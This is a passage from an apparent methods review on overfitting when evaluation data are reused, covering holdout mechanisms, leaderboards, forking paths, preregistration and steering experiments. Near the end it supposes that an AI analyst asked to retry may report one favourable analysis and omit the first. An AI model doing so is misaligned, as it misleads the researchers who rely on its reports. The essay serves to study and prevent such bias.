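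A short calculation reproduces that figure. A variable that passes the holdout filter by chance has an average correlation of about 0.015 on the holdout data. Adding up 500 such variables gives a signal of 7.6 and noise of $\sqrt{500}$, or 22.4, so the sum is shifted by 0.34 standard deviations. A normal variable with that shift falls on the right side of zero 63% of the time.

With Thresholdout and $T = 0.04$, the analyst did essentially no overfitting to the holdout. The training and holdout correlations were nearly always within the threshold of each other, so Thresholdout returned the training values and the analyst learned almost nothing about the particular items in the holdout. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 0.04, because Thresholdout also returns the training accuracy when the two accuracies are that close. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables carried a weak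 real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

The guarantee assumes that the items are independent draws from one source, every query is an average over items, and nobody sees the holdout except through the program. For 100 queries, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the constants in the main theorem also require about 1.4 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in the experiment and say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

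Looser settings don't solve the problem for a small project. When success rates are near 50%, scores on two sets of 200 questions differ by more than 4 percentage points about 42% of the time by chance alone. So with $T = 0.04$, noise would use up the budget within a few queries.

### The Ladder

During machine-learning competitions, teams use their scores on a public leaderboard to improve their next entries. Blum and Hardt (2015) observed in *The Ladder* that such a leaderboard only needs an accurate score for the best entry so far. Their mechanism, the Ladder, compares each new entry's loss (such as its error rate) with the best published loss. If the new loss is lower by more than a step $\eta$, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team can't tell whether the entry was slightly better or much worse.

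Losses lie between 0 and 1 and every published improvement is at least about $\eta$, so the team can see at most about $1/\eta$ improvements. Even a long series of entries therefore reveals little about the test items. With a suitable $\eta$, the error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ entries, however the team chooses them.

Blum and Hardt also simulated an attack on leaderboards. The attacker submitted random guesses for 12,000 yes-or-no labels, 4,000 of which counted for the public score. It then combined the submissions that scored above 50% by majority vote and submitted the result. When the leaderboard published nearly exact scores, the attacker's public score improved steadily with the number of submissions, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. Against the Ladder, the same kind of attack produced only a small bias.

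This experiment used a version of the Ladder that calculates its step from the data. A new entry has to beat the previous best by $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, so the step is about one standard error. If the invented team has 200 questions and each change to the method alters 20% of the outcomes, the step is 3.2 points.

The proof assumes independent items and one sequence of entries per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Five colleagues who each track their own best score and then share their results have, in effect, five accounts. The Ladder also can't provide a heat map of scores across layers and strengths, because it withholds the score of any setting that doesn't improve on the previous best.

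### Why a few hundred prompts gain little from the guarantees

With 200 questions and 100 entries, the Ladder's rate is 0.37, again with the constant set to 1. A guarantee that a success rate is within 37 percentage points of the truth is useless. The problem also occurs in practice. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small.

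*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) compares the best available worst-case bounds with splitting the data and using a fresh piece for each query. The bounds did better only when both the dataset and the number of rounds were large. The paper also proposes a less pessimistic method, Guess and Check, which uses one part of the data to produce an estimate with an interval and a holdout to check it. If the check succeeds, the analyst sees only the estimate. If it fails, the analyst gets a rounded holdout value, and later checks become stricter. In the paper's tests, this method beat the simple baselines on datasets of about 2,000 items or more.

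Most steering projects have fewer items than that and return to the holdout perhaps five or ten times. At that scale, splitting the data is at least as good as the more complex methods and much easier to explain in a paper. Projects that split their data can still usefully borrow those methods' habit of revealing less about the holdout results.

### ImageNet and Kaggle held up better than the theory allows

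These bounds cover even an analyst who tries to overfit as much as possible. Ordinary researchers seem to overfit much less. The best evidence comes from image recognition, where people tuned models on the same test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

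Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and the pattern across models suggests that this, rather than a decade of overfitting, explains the drop in accuracy. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test sets, so overfitting should have made their accuracy fall further. Instead, each point of improvement on the old test set came with 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

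Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to how the replication matched new images to old ones. The matching relied on a noisy measure of how readily people accept an image's label. Correcting for the noise with new measurements left 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points unexplained. Overfitting through reuse could account for some of that remainder, but so could other differences between the two sets.

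The evidence from Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, is mixed. Kaggle calculates public scores on one part of the test set and decides the final ranking on another. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues wrote that comparing scores on the two parts frequently reveals significant overfitting. In 2015, Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 entries to a contest on predicting photo quality, with 3,600 public test items, and found very little overfitting.

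*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots contests with large gaps between public and private scores, but it picked some of them because their gaps were the largest. One of its main examples, a sales-forecasting contest called M5, used different weeks of sales for the two scores, so a change in shopping habits could produce a gap without any overfitting.

One explanation for the limited damage is that the models are alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers make highly similar predictions, so one is less likely to outscore another by chance. High accuracy also helps, because the scores of very accurate models vary less by chance. Another explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are unknowingly running something like the Ladder.

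The similarity argument applies to some steering searches. Interventions at neighbouring layers and strengths tend to succeed on the same questions, but rewritten prompts often don't. The argument from limited feedback applies less well, because steering researchers often read the failed answers and rewrite a prompt to fix them, and each answer they read gives them far more information than a score does.

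The biggest difference between ImageNet and the invented team's held-out set is size. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of 0.19 points. Even the best of a million equally good models with independent sampling errors would score only about one point too high. On the team's 200 questions, the best of ten could score more than 5 points too high. ImageNet's history is therefore little evidence of whether a team can safely reuse a few hundred prompts.

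A private test set still becomes less reliable with reuse, because every published score reveals something about it. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning-puzzle contest, acknowledged this risk after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. If all the entries had been equally good, with true success rates near 50% and scores that varied independently by chance, the best score would have been about 19 points too high. The real inflation must have been much smaller, since entries differ in quality and their chance errors are correlated, but its size can't be determined from the scores alone.

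### Loops that propose and keep their own changes

A program that rewrites prompts, scores them and keeps the best can test on the same held-out questions hundreds of times, whereas a person gets tired after ten. An AI agent that writes its own evaluation code can also change the analysis as it goes.

Hu and Tang ran such loops with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each of 20 generations, the model saw some of its failures and wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a selection set. The selection set was the same in every generation. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 questions not used in the loop. In a study they planned in advance, with eight runs per condition, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

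This is large, but much smaller than the worst case allows. Given the reported noise, picking the best of 80 equally good rewrites fixed in advance would already overstate its score by roughly 7 to 21 points on 16 questions. A loop that keeps only clear winners doesn't combine hundreds of features that look good by chance, as Smith's analyst does, so the small selection set probably did more harm than the adaptivity.

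They found the same problem when the loop started from a good instruction and when they used GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser. All these results are for 16 selection questions:

| Search | Reported gain (points) | Gain on 600 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Loop from a good instruction, question types | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Loop from a good instruction, banking requests | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA from a simple prompt, question types | 38.8 | 19.2 |
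| GEPA from a simple prompt, banking requests | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA from a simple prompt, maths problems | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA from its own best prompt, question types | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA from its own best prompt, banking requests | 25.0 | 4.1 |

These figures concern the validation scores that a user sees while the optimiser runs. They don't undermine GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

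A larger selection set always made the reported gain more accurate, but didn't always produce a better prompt. On question classification, going from 16 to 256 selection questions raised the loops' true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points with a small model and from 14.0 to 20.4 with a larger one. On maths problems it made no clear difference. GEPA's true gains also didn't grow, perhaps because smaller sets let it try many more prompts within the same budget.

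Stricter rules for accepting a change didn't help. Choosing a rewrite on half of the 16 questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below keeping the rewrite that scored best, with a standard error of 1.2. Requiring a statistically significant improvement lowered scores on question types by 7 to 12 points, because the loop rejected too many good changes. Drawing a new selection set for every generation didn't raise the final gain in a test with only three runs.

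### A held-out gate inside the loop

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) includes a held-out test in its repair loop. The system diagnoses why an agent fails on questions about long chat histories, has a language model write a repair, and tries the repair on 50 questions. If it helps, the system scores it on 100 others and keeps it unless accuracy falls.

In one early run, accuracy rose by 0.18 on the 50 questions but by only 0.04 on the held-out data. Five later runs with new splits of the data ended with held-out gains of 0.08, 0.06, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.01. Of the 44 repairs the model wrote, 27 failed on the first 50 questions and one failed an automatic code check. The held-out test rejected two of the remaining 16, which doesn't really support Nakajima's claim that the gate rejected many overfitted repairs.

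The gate is lenient because it accepts any repair that doesn't lower the score. A useless repair that changes 12 of the 100 answers at random has about a 60% chance of passing. In the run that ended at 0.01, for example, five successive prompt changes passed with measured gains of 0.01, 0.07, 0.09, 0.00 and 0.01, but the final version fixed seven answers and broke six. If the gate had required a gain of one standard error, as in the Ladder, the threshold would have been about 0.035, and three of those five changes would have failed.

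The gains of 0.05 to 0.10 are also likely to be somewhat too high, because Nakajima measured them on questions that had already been used, up to four times in one run, to choose which repairs to keep. Nakajima acknowledges this and proposes a third set for the final score, but didn't use one.

### Rules for going back

The team should log every access to the confirmation set and publish the total. An access is any event that gives information from the set to a person or program that can still change the method. This includes seeing scores or plots, rerunning the evaluation after a bug fix, and looking through failed answers. Each log entry should record the date, the version tested and what the team saw. If an automated agent does the research, a scoring service should hold the questions and keep the log, with both out of reach of the agent's code.

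**Each check should reveal as little as possible.** An argument from the Thresholdout paper shows how much this can help. Five yes-or-no answers have at most 32 possible combinations, so a team could end up with at most 32 versions. On 200 questions with success rates near 50%, the average overstatement is then at most 9 points under the normal model. Five exact scores allow more than 300 billion combinations, and the limit rises to 26 points. Few teams would come near either limit, but a script that prints only "better by at least 3 points" or "not better" takes no extra work. The team can study scores and failures in detail on the selection set.

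**A team should replace the set on a schedule.** It should decide in advance how many times it can use each set, and retire a set immediately if anyone reads the answers. A retired set can still serve as selection data. Writing new questions later is risky because they may be harder or easier than the old ones, and then nobody can tell whether a change in scores comes from overuse of the old set or from the difference in difficulty. Recht and colleagues ran into this problem, and say that a second random sample, hidden for years, would have avoided it. So a team should write all its questions at once and divide them at random into sealed sets. Smaller sets make small gains harder to detect. If steering changes 20% of answers, one set of 620 questions can reliably detect a gain of 5 points, while each third of it can reliably detect only a gain of about 8.5 points.

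One set should stay unopened until the work is finished, and it needs to be large enough to give a reliable result. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a search-engine benchmark, compared a public leaderboard of 5,793 queries with 45 private queries. The leading system came third or fourth on average on the private queries, but its rank varied widely because there were so few. Hu and Tang tested a small-scale version of this rule by scoring only the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many real gains, and they estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

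## Analysis choices that depend on the data without a visible search

A team can run a single analysis on new questions and still report too large a gain. Suppose the invented team fixes its steering setting, generates answers to 150 new questions, and reads some of the answers before deciding how to score them. The steered model admits ignorance on 60 questions, or 40%, the same rate as the unsteered model. But 15 of the steered answers are incoherent, and none of those admits ignorance. The team decides that incoherent answers are not evidence about honesty, excludes them, and reports 60 out of 135, or 44.4%, a gain of 4.4 percentage points.

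Suppose instead that ten of the 15 incoherent answers had just repeated "I don't know". Dropping all 15 would leave 50 out of 135, a loss of 3 points. The team might well have kept them, on the grounds that the model did admit ignorance, if clumsily. Either decision is easy to defend, and the team makes only one of them. But because the team decides after seeing the answers, its choice raises the score in the first case and prevents a fall in the second.

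### A single test with many possible versions

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why this is a multiple-comparisons problem. Let $T$ be a statistical test, $y$ the data, and $\phi$ the choices behind the analysis, such as which cases to exclude. They distinguish these procedures:

- $T(y;\phi)$: the researcher fixes the choices beforehand and runs one test.
- $T(y;\phi(y))$: the researcher runs one test, but would have made other choices if the data had been different.
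- $T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$: the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

A p-value can be invalid even if the researcher ran only one test, as researchers accused of running many often truthfully say they did. The p-value is the probability that noise alone would produce a result at least this extreme, so calculating it requires knowing what the researcher would have done with other data.

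Gelman and Loken's examples include a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. A pattern in only red or only pink would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while a similar paper in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Gelman and Loken accept that Beall and Tracy were not fishing for a result, and they don't claim that the theory is false. They argue that the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, especially when effects are small and measurements are noisy.

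The size of the bias depends on how much the researcher saw before choosing. Suppose a team has two equally good metrics whose chance errors are independent. With 150 questions and 20% of outcomes changed by steering, the measured gain on each metric has a standard error of about 3.7 points. Scoring everything on both metrics and reporting the better one overstates the gain by 2.1 points on average. If the team instead reads 20 of the answers, adopts the metric that looks better on those, and then scores all 150, the overstatement is

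$$2.1 \times \sqrt{20/150} \approx 0.8 \text{ points}$$

It falls to zero if the team leaves those 20 questions out of the final score.

Forking paths leave no record of the alternative analyses, which is the main reason they need different remedies from those for a layer sweep or repeated use of a confirmation set.

| Problem | What the team does | Record of alternatives | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
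| Explicit sweep | Scores many candidates and keeps the best | The grid of scores | Score the winner once on a confirmation set |
| Adaptive analysis | Uses earlier scores to design later versions | A log, if the team keeps one | Limit access, or use fresh data for each round |
| Forking paths | Runs one analysis that suits the data | Usually none | Fix the analysis in advance, or run every defensible version |

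As the example of the incoherent answers shows, a confirmation set solves the problem only if the team sets the scoring rules before reading any of the confirmation answers. Counting unreadable answers as failures, as Ye and colleagues did, removes the choice of whether to drop them.

### Running all the defensible analyses

If nobody fixed the analysis in advance, a multiverse analysis can show how much the choices affect the results. The researcher lists the defensible options for each choice and runs the analysis with every combination, or specification. A specification curve shows the resulting estimates sorted from smallest to largest, with the options that produced each one marked underneath. A reader can then see whether, say, all the large gains come from the same judge.

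The invented team could cross two rules for incoherent answers with three judges, two metrics and six question templates, which makes 72 specifications. All 72 should test the same claim, so the layer shouldn't be one of the choices that vary, because steering at layer 14 and steering at layer 20 are different interventions. To check whether its whole procedure is robust, the team can repeat the search for the best layer within each specification, since a different metric might have picked a different layer.

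Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, see multiverse analysis mainly as a way to criticise or reflect on a study, and warn against taking it too seriously as a way to find the right answer. One trap is the "illusion of probability", treating the share of specifications that show a gain as the probability that steering works. A gain in 70 of the 72 specifications does not make that probability 97%, because the specifications share the same answers and may all be wrong together, and some may be much better analyses than others.

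Researchers can also disagree about what belongs in the multiverse. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same surveys of teenagers. One team concluded that digital technology has at most a small association with well-being. The other looked at girls and social media and found a substantial negative association. Some of the spread in a multiverse's results may come from mixing different questions rather than from uncertainty about the answer to one question.

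### 15,840 ways to find a circuit

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied this method to circuit discovery. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and a circuit could be one source for that description. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same model and software would file the same description.

The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The analysis varied seven choices, taking every option from published code:

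| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to score connections | 7 |
| Method of ablation | 7 |
| Altered prompts used for ablation | 4, for five of the ablation methods |
| Metric for judging a circuit | 4 |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 |
| Prompt format | 2 |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 |

One objective crashed on every run, which left 15,840 specifications. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement with two parts: whether early, middle or late layers dominate it, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The main result is the share of pairs of specifications whose statements differ:

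$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of specifications that produced statement $c$ and $N$ is the total. Only 7,561 specifications produced a statement at all, and 73.2% of their pairs disagreed. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of them. The next most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale had decided beforehand that a statement would be fit to file only if at least 80% of specifications agreed on it.

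| Pairs compared | Share that disagree |
|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Same sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same ablation method | 70.1% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| All, with size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Resampling the prompts can change many of a circuit's edges, but here it hardly affected the statement. The analyst's settings affected it much more, and fixing any one setting left most of the disagreement in place.

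The 27.1% is an average over circuit sizes with very different rates of disagreement. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges all gave the same statement, possibly because circuits that large include nearly every component. In the study's results by size, which use the full two-part statement, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed at each size up to 2,000 edges. Pooling those sizes gives about 45%, so an analyst who wants a small, readable circuit faces more disagreement than the average suggests.

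### How much the discarded specifications matter

In 52.3% of the specifications, no circuit passed the threshold, so they produced no statement. The share lost varied widely by metric. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much a model's output changes without the circuit, lost 0.3% of its specifications. Sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, lost 77.9%, and the other two metrics lost 63% and 68%. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%.

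This especially affects the 59.4% figure. The number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, so more than three quarters of the same-metric pairs used comprehensiveness. The figure is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if regulators required one of the other metrics. Mahale disclosed the uneven losses before locking the analysis plan, so the losses don't suggest that anyone chose the rule to get a result. But disclosing them doesn't make the surviving specifications representative.

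The evidence also comes from one small model and one task. Mahale registered a replication on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared. Larger models have more components, which could make the statements agree more or less often.

### Different circuits, one computation?

Two circuits can contain different connections and still do the same thing, because a model may have several routes to the same answer. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found with rare words also helped with common ones. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.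 Repeated searches with the same kind of words also gave different circuits that worked equally well. As a check, they trained small models that used separate components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference.

If the same is true of GPT-2, Mahale's analysts may be describing parts of one mechanism. Mahale replies that the circuits don't behave alike. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracies. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 for none, 1 for perfect), was 0.015.

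This reply is weaker than it looks. Circuit accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, rising with circuit size, and a third of the surviving circuits had only ten edges. A circuit with 51% accuracy is probably guessing between the two names, so we shouldn't expect two such circuits to give matching answers. Guessing can't explain why kappa was also near zero for the largest circuits, which were more accurate. But the random samples contained different prompts, and the paper doesn't make clear whether all circuits answered the same examples. If they didn't, kappa would be near zero whatever the circuits compute.

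The low overlap between circuits has a similar weakness. The median pair shared 4% of its edges, but almost a quarter of all pairs combine a ten-edge circuit with one of at least 5,000 edges, and such a pair can't share more than 0.2%.

The study therefore gives good evidence that the written statement depends on the analyst's settings, and much weaker evidence that the circuits do different things. The first finding alone is a problem for official documentation, because a regulator who receives one filing that credits early layers and another that credits late layers can't tell whether both describe the same mechanism.

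### Predictions locked before the test

Preregistration means writing down the hypotheses, the analysis and the criteria for success before seeing the data that will test them. In interpretability, researchers often do this by committing a document to a public code repository, which records the date and any later edits. Some also publish a cryptographic hash of the criteria, as Xun did for the steering detector.

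Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied long calculations in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest correctly. They investigated which layers write the sign, and whether removing a "minus" direction from the activations there would change it. They used 1,000 cases to choose layers and set criteria, and kept 2,253 for testing. Before computing any held-out result for a model, they locked a document with six predictions about that model, each usually with a numerical pass mark.

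| Model | Confirmed | Near miss | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemma | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The experiments confirmed 23 of the 29 scored predictions. Phi's sign-writing layers were as easy to locate as any other model's, but the most informative prediction was that steering there would change at most 10% of the wrong signs. Steering changed 4.1% of them, compared with 57.5% for Mistral. Without the locked document, a reader might suspect that the researchers had invented the distinction between locating and steering to explain a failed experiment.

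The total of 23 includes Llama's steering result, which the researchers added later and label exploratory. Without it, the count is 22 of 28. The labels "miss" and "near miss" are also not fully consistent. At both of Qwen's registered layers, two groups of cases fell in the opposite order to the one predicted, which counts as a miss. The order was also wrong at two of Gemma's layers and right at only one, but this counts as a near miss.

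The Gemma result has a more serious problem, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers chose the layers. According to the main text, they chose layers 58 and 60 using the first 1,000 cases. According to the preregistration appendix, the locked layers were 55 and 58, and the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. The only prediction confirmed for Gemma was that steering would change signs, and the 18 sign changes reported match the total for a run at layers 58 and 60. If the appendix is right about how the researchers found those layers, this was not a clean held-out test. Random directions of the same size changed almost nothing, so selection is unlikely to have created the effect, but it may have made it look larger.

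The abstract also leads with the largest of ten steering results, in which the intervention changed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama's calculus problems. The same intervention changed 8 of 12 in the earlier cases. Locking the criteria for each result doesn't prevent researchers from putting the largest one first.

### A prediction that came out backwards

In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) preregistered a prediction about the geometry of Gemma 2 2B. Any two directions in activation space define a plane. Richards carried a pair of reference directions around a small loop in such a plane, following how the next layer transforms them, and measured how far they had rotated when they returned to the start. The holonomy is this rotation divided by the loop's area, and it measures how strongly the space curves there.

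Richards predicted that planes built from two sparse-autoencoder features active on the text would have more holonomy than planes built from one active and one inactive feature. The difference had to be at least 25% to count. Across 390 passages, the planes with two active features instead had about a quarter less holonomy (95% interval: 14% to 36% less).

Preregistration mattered here because either result could have fit a plausible explanation. After seeing the data, Richards suggested that directions a model uses strongly together may lie in smoother regions, where holonomy is low. If the paper had opened with that idea, the same numbers would have looked like a successful prediction. Because the plan was registered, readers can treat it as a new hypothesis that needs its own test.

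The original prediction failed under the registered rule, but the reversal may not be large. The interval includes reductions smaller than 25%, the minimum Richards had set for an important effect.

The plan also couldn't ensure that the measurement was valid. In a check made after the main analysis, distortion in the procedure for carrying directions around the loop accounted for about 40% of the variation in the difference between the two kinds of plane. Richards had also planned to check whether the loops lay near ordinary activations, but 390 examples were too few to estimate the statistics that the preferred method needed in 2,304 dimensions, so Richards used a simpler substitute registered in advance.

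### What a registered plan can't do, and how to report changes to it

Preregistration lets readers notice if a team changes its metric, exclusions or pass mark to suit the result, but the pass mark may still be easy to meet. In the sign-error study, Mistral's average change of −0.317 met one part of a prediction, for which the limit was −0.30. Readers need to know why that limit was chosen to judge how impressive the result is. A plan can also omit a choice, such as what to do with empty answers, and that choice then depends on the data. Registration also doesn't show how many other plans the team registered but never reported.

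Preregistration also protects less when the team already knows the data. Gelman and Loken say it is hardly possible for most of their own projects, which often use public data that many people have studied. Where new data are easy to get, they recommend exploring freely first and then running a separate, preregistered replication. They describe a group led by Nosek that did this after finding a large, significant effect. The replication should have had over 99% power, but it gave a p-value of 0.59. This approach suits steering researchers well because they can usually generate new prompts for a second experiment. Registering a plan for a benchmark whose layer curves they have already seen protects them much less.

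Most plans need some changes, and readers need to know whether a change affected the conclusion. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether medical advice from language models leaves out important information, reports its changes well. The registered plan excluded empty answers, but the final analysis gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a harm score of 4. A table lists both rules and the difference between them. It also shows that under the registered rule, five of the six models met the criterion and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08).

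*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI models, discloses that it omits several registered analyses, including its specification curve. Disclosing the omission is better than not mentioning it, but readers still can't tell whether the missing curve would have weakened the conclusions. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) identifies which of its five experiments was not preregistered and explains that the researchers settled that experiment's analysis rules after data collection began. The paper's table also has a column for how each change affects the interpretation.

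A team can combine these practices by recording the following for every change:

1. What the plan required and what the team did instead.
2. The date of the decision, and whether anyone had seen the affected result. Mahale keeps this record in a file that allows additions but no edits.
3. The result under the original rule, or the reason why the team couldn't compute it.
4. Whether the claim is still a test of the registered prediction or has become exploratory.

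### AI agents take different paths too

People increasingly give data analysis to AI agents, which disagree about the correct analysis much as humans do. In a well-known experiment, 29 teams of human analysts used the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference.

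In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for one stock-market fund and asked each to test six hypotheses. Much of the disagreement came from a few choices. For the trend in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points per year, and whether an agent counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variance. For market efficiency, one way of computing a common measure gave a typical rise of 1.6% per year, and another gave a fall of 0.6%.

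Written reviews by other agents left the spread almost unchanged. It shrank when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. Agreement between agents that have read the same examples is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right. Different Claude models also preferred different measures, so the choice of model is another forking path.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents built on four models chose their own data cleaning and statistical methods. Balaji and colleagues summarise work of this kind in which the spread of conclusions was similar to that among human teams and could shift with the choice of model or an assigned persona. An AI reviewer judged 86% of the reports sound, so screening out poor analyses doesn't remove the variation. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that even repeating the same request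 with identical settings could change the results.

None of these experiments analysed steering data, but a steering team could easily make the same mistake. If an agent's first analysis shows no gain and the team asks it to try again, the second report may present one sensible-looking analysis and not mention the first. The team can avoid this by having the agent write the scoring code using the selection set, then running that code unchanged on the confirmation answers. If the team wants the agent to choose the analysis freely, the team should fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them.

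Agents also make multiverse analysis much cheaper. Gao and Xiao used separate agents to list the possible choices in ten published papers, reject invalid ones before seeing any estimates, run the rest and check the code. This took hours and tens of dollars per paper. The published effects mostly kept their direction but often lost statistical significance. However, the agents in the trading experiment explored a narrower range of methods than human researchers had, so a person should add to the list of choices before the agents run the analyses.

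## Testing a selected winner

Suppose the hypothetical team keeps its steering strength fixed and tries its vector at each of 32 layers on the same 400 questions. Steering at every layer improves accuracy over the unsteered model, by between 3.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Layer 14 gives the largest improvement, turning 53 failures into successes and 27 successes into failures, for a net gain of 26 questions. Layer 15 has a net gain of 24. Any two layers give different results on only about 4% of the questions, so the chance errors in their gains have a correlation of about 0.9.

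If the team had chosen layer 14 in advance, the standard error of its gain would be 2.2 points and the 95% interval would run from 2.2 to 10.8. That interval is too optimistic because the team picked the layer for its high score. To get a valid interval, the team can score the layer on fresh data, correct for comparing all 32 layers, or work out how selecting the highest score changes its distribution.

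### Fresh data and the paired bootstrap

The team could have chosen the layer on half of its questions and kept the other half for confirmation. Suppose layer 14 wins on the first 200 questions with a gain of 7.5 points, and gains 5.5 on the other 200. A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the second figure:

1. For each confirmation question, subtract the unsteered result from the steered one, which gives 1, 0 or −1.
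2. Draw 200 questions at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and average their differences.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages are the ends of the interval.

The interval runs from about −0.7 to 11.7 points. Selection does not inflate the estimate of 5.5, but 200 questions are too few to rule out zero. Drawing the steered and unsteered answers separately would raise the standard error from 3.1 points to 4.9, because it ignores that both models tend to miss the same questions.

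If the questions come in groups, such as five rewordings of each, the team should resample whole groups when bootstrapping. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) simulated health studies in which each person contributed 8 to 30 similar recordings and nothing predicted the diagnosis. Bootstrapping the recordings gave a false positive in 68% to 80% of studies, against a nominal rate of 5%. Bootstrapping people reduced this to between 10% and 17%. Alve attributes the remaining excess to the cross-validated fitting, which the bootstrap did not repeat. That problem doesn't arise when the team scores a fixed steering vector on new groups.

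### Correcting for all 32 layers

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to use all 400 questions for both choosing and testing:

1. Count every candidate the team scored, including abandoned ones. Call the number $m$.
2. Calculate the winner's p-value as if it were the only candidate.
3. Multiply the p-value by $m$, up to a maximum of 1. For an interval, replace the 95% level with $1 - 0.05/m$.

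Multiplying layer 14's p-value of 0.0037 by 32 gives 0.12. The interval extends 3.16 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, so it runs from −0.5 to 13.5.

Bonferroni is valid however the candidates' errors are related, but it is wasteful when they are alike. If all 32 layers gave identical answers, the team would have had only one chance to be lucky, and Bonferroni would still correct for 32. A maximum-statistic permutation test takes the similarity into account:

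1. Record the largest gain or loss at any layer.
2. Toss a coin for each question. On tails, reverse the sign of that question's difference at all 32 layers.
3. Recalculate the 32 gains and keep the largest in absolute size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times, say 9,999.
5. Calculate $p = (1 + b)/(B + 1)$, where $b$ is the number of repeats that matched or beat the real result.

The coin tosses imitate a world in which steering helps and harms equally often. Each toss applies to every layer, so layers that succeed on the same questions still do so in the imitation data. Their gains then rise and fall together, and the largest is not much larger than a typical one. Under the normal model, the cut-off for 32 layers falls as the correlation rises:

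| Correlation between layers | Cut-off (standard errors) | Half-width of interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 4.3 |

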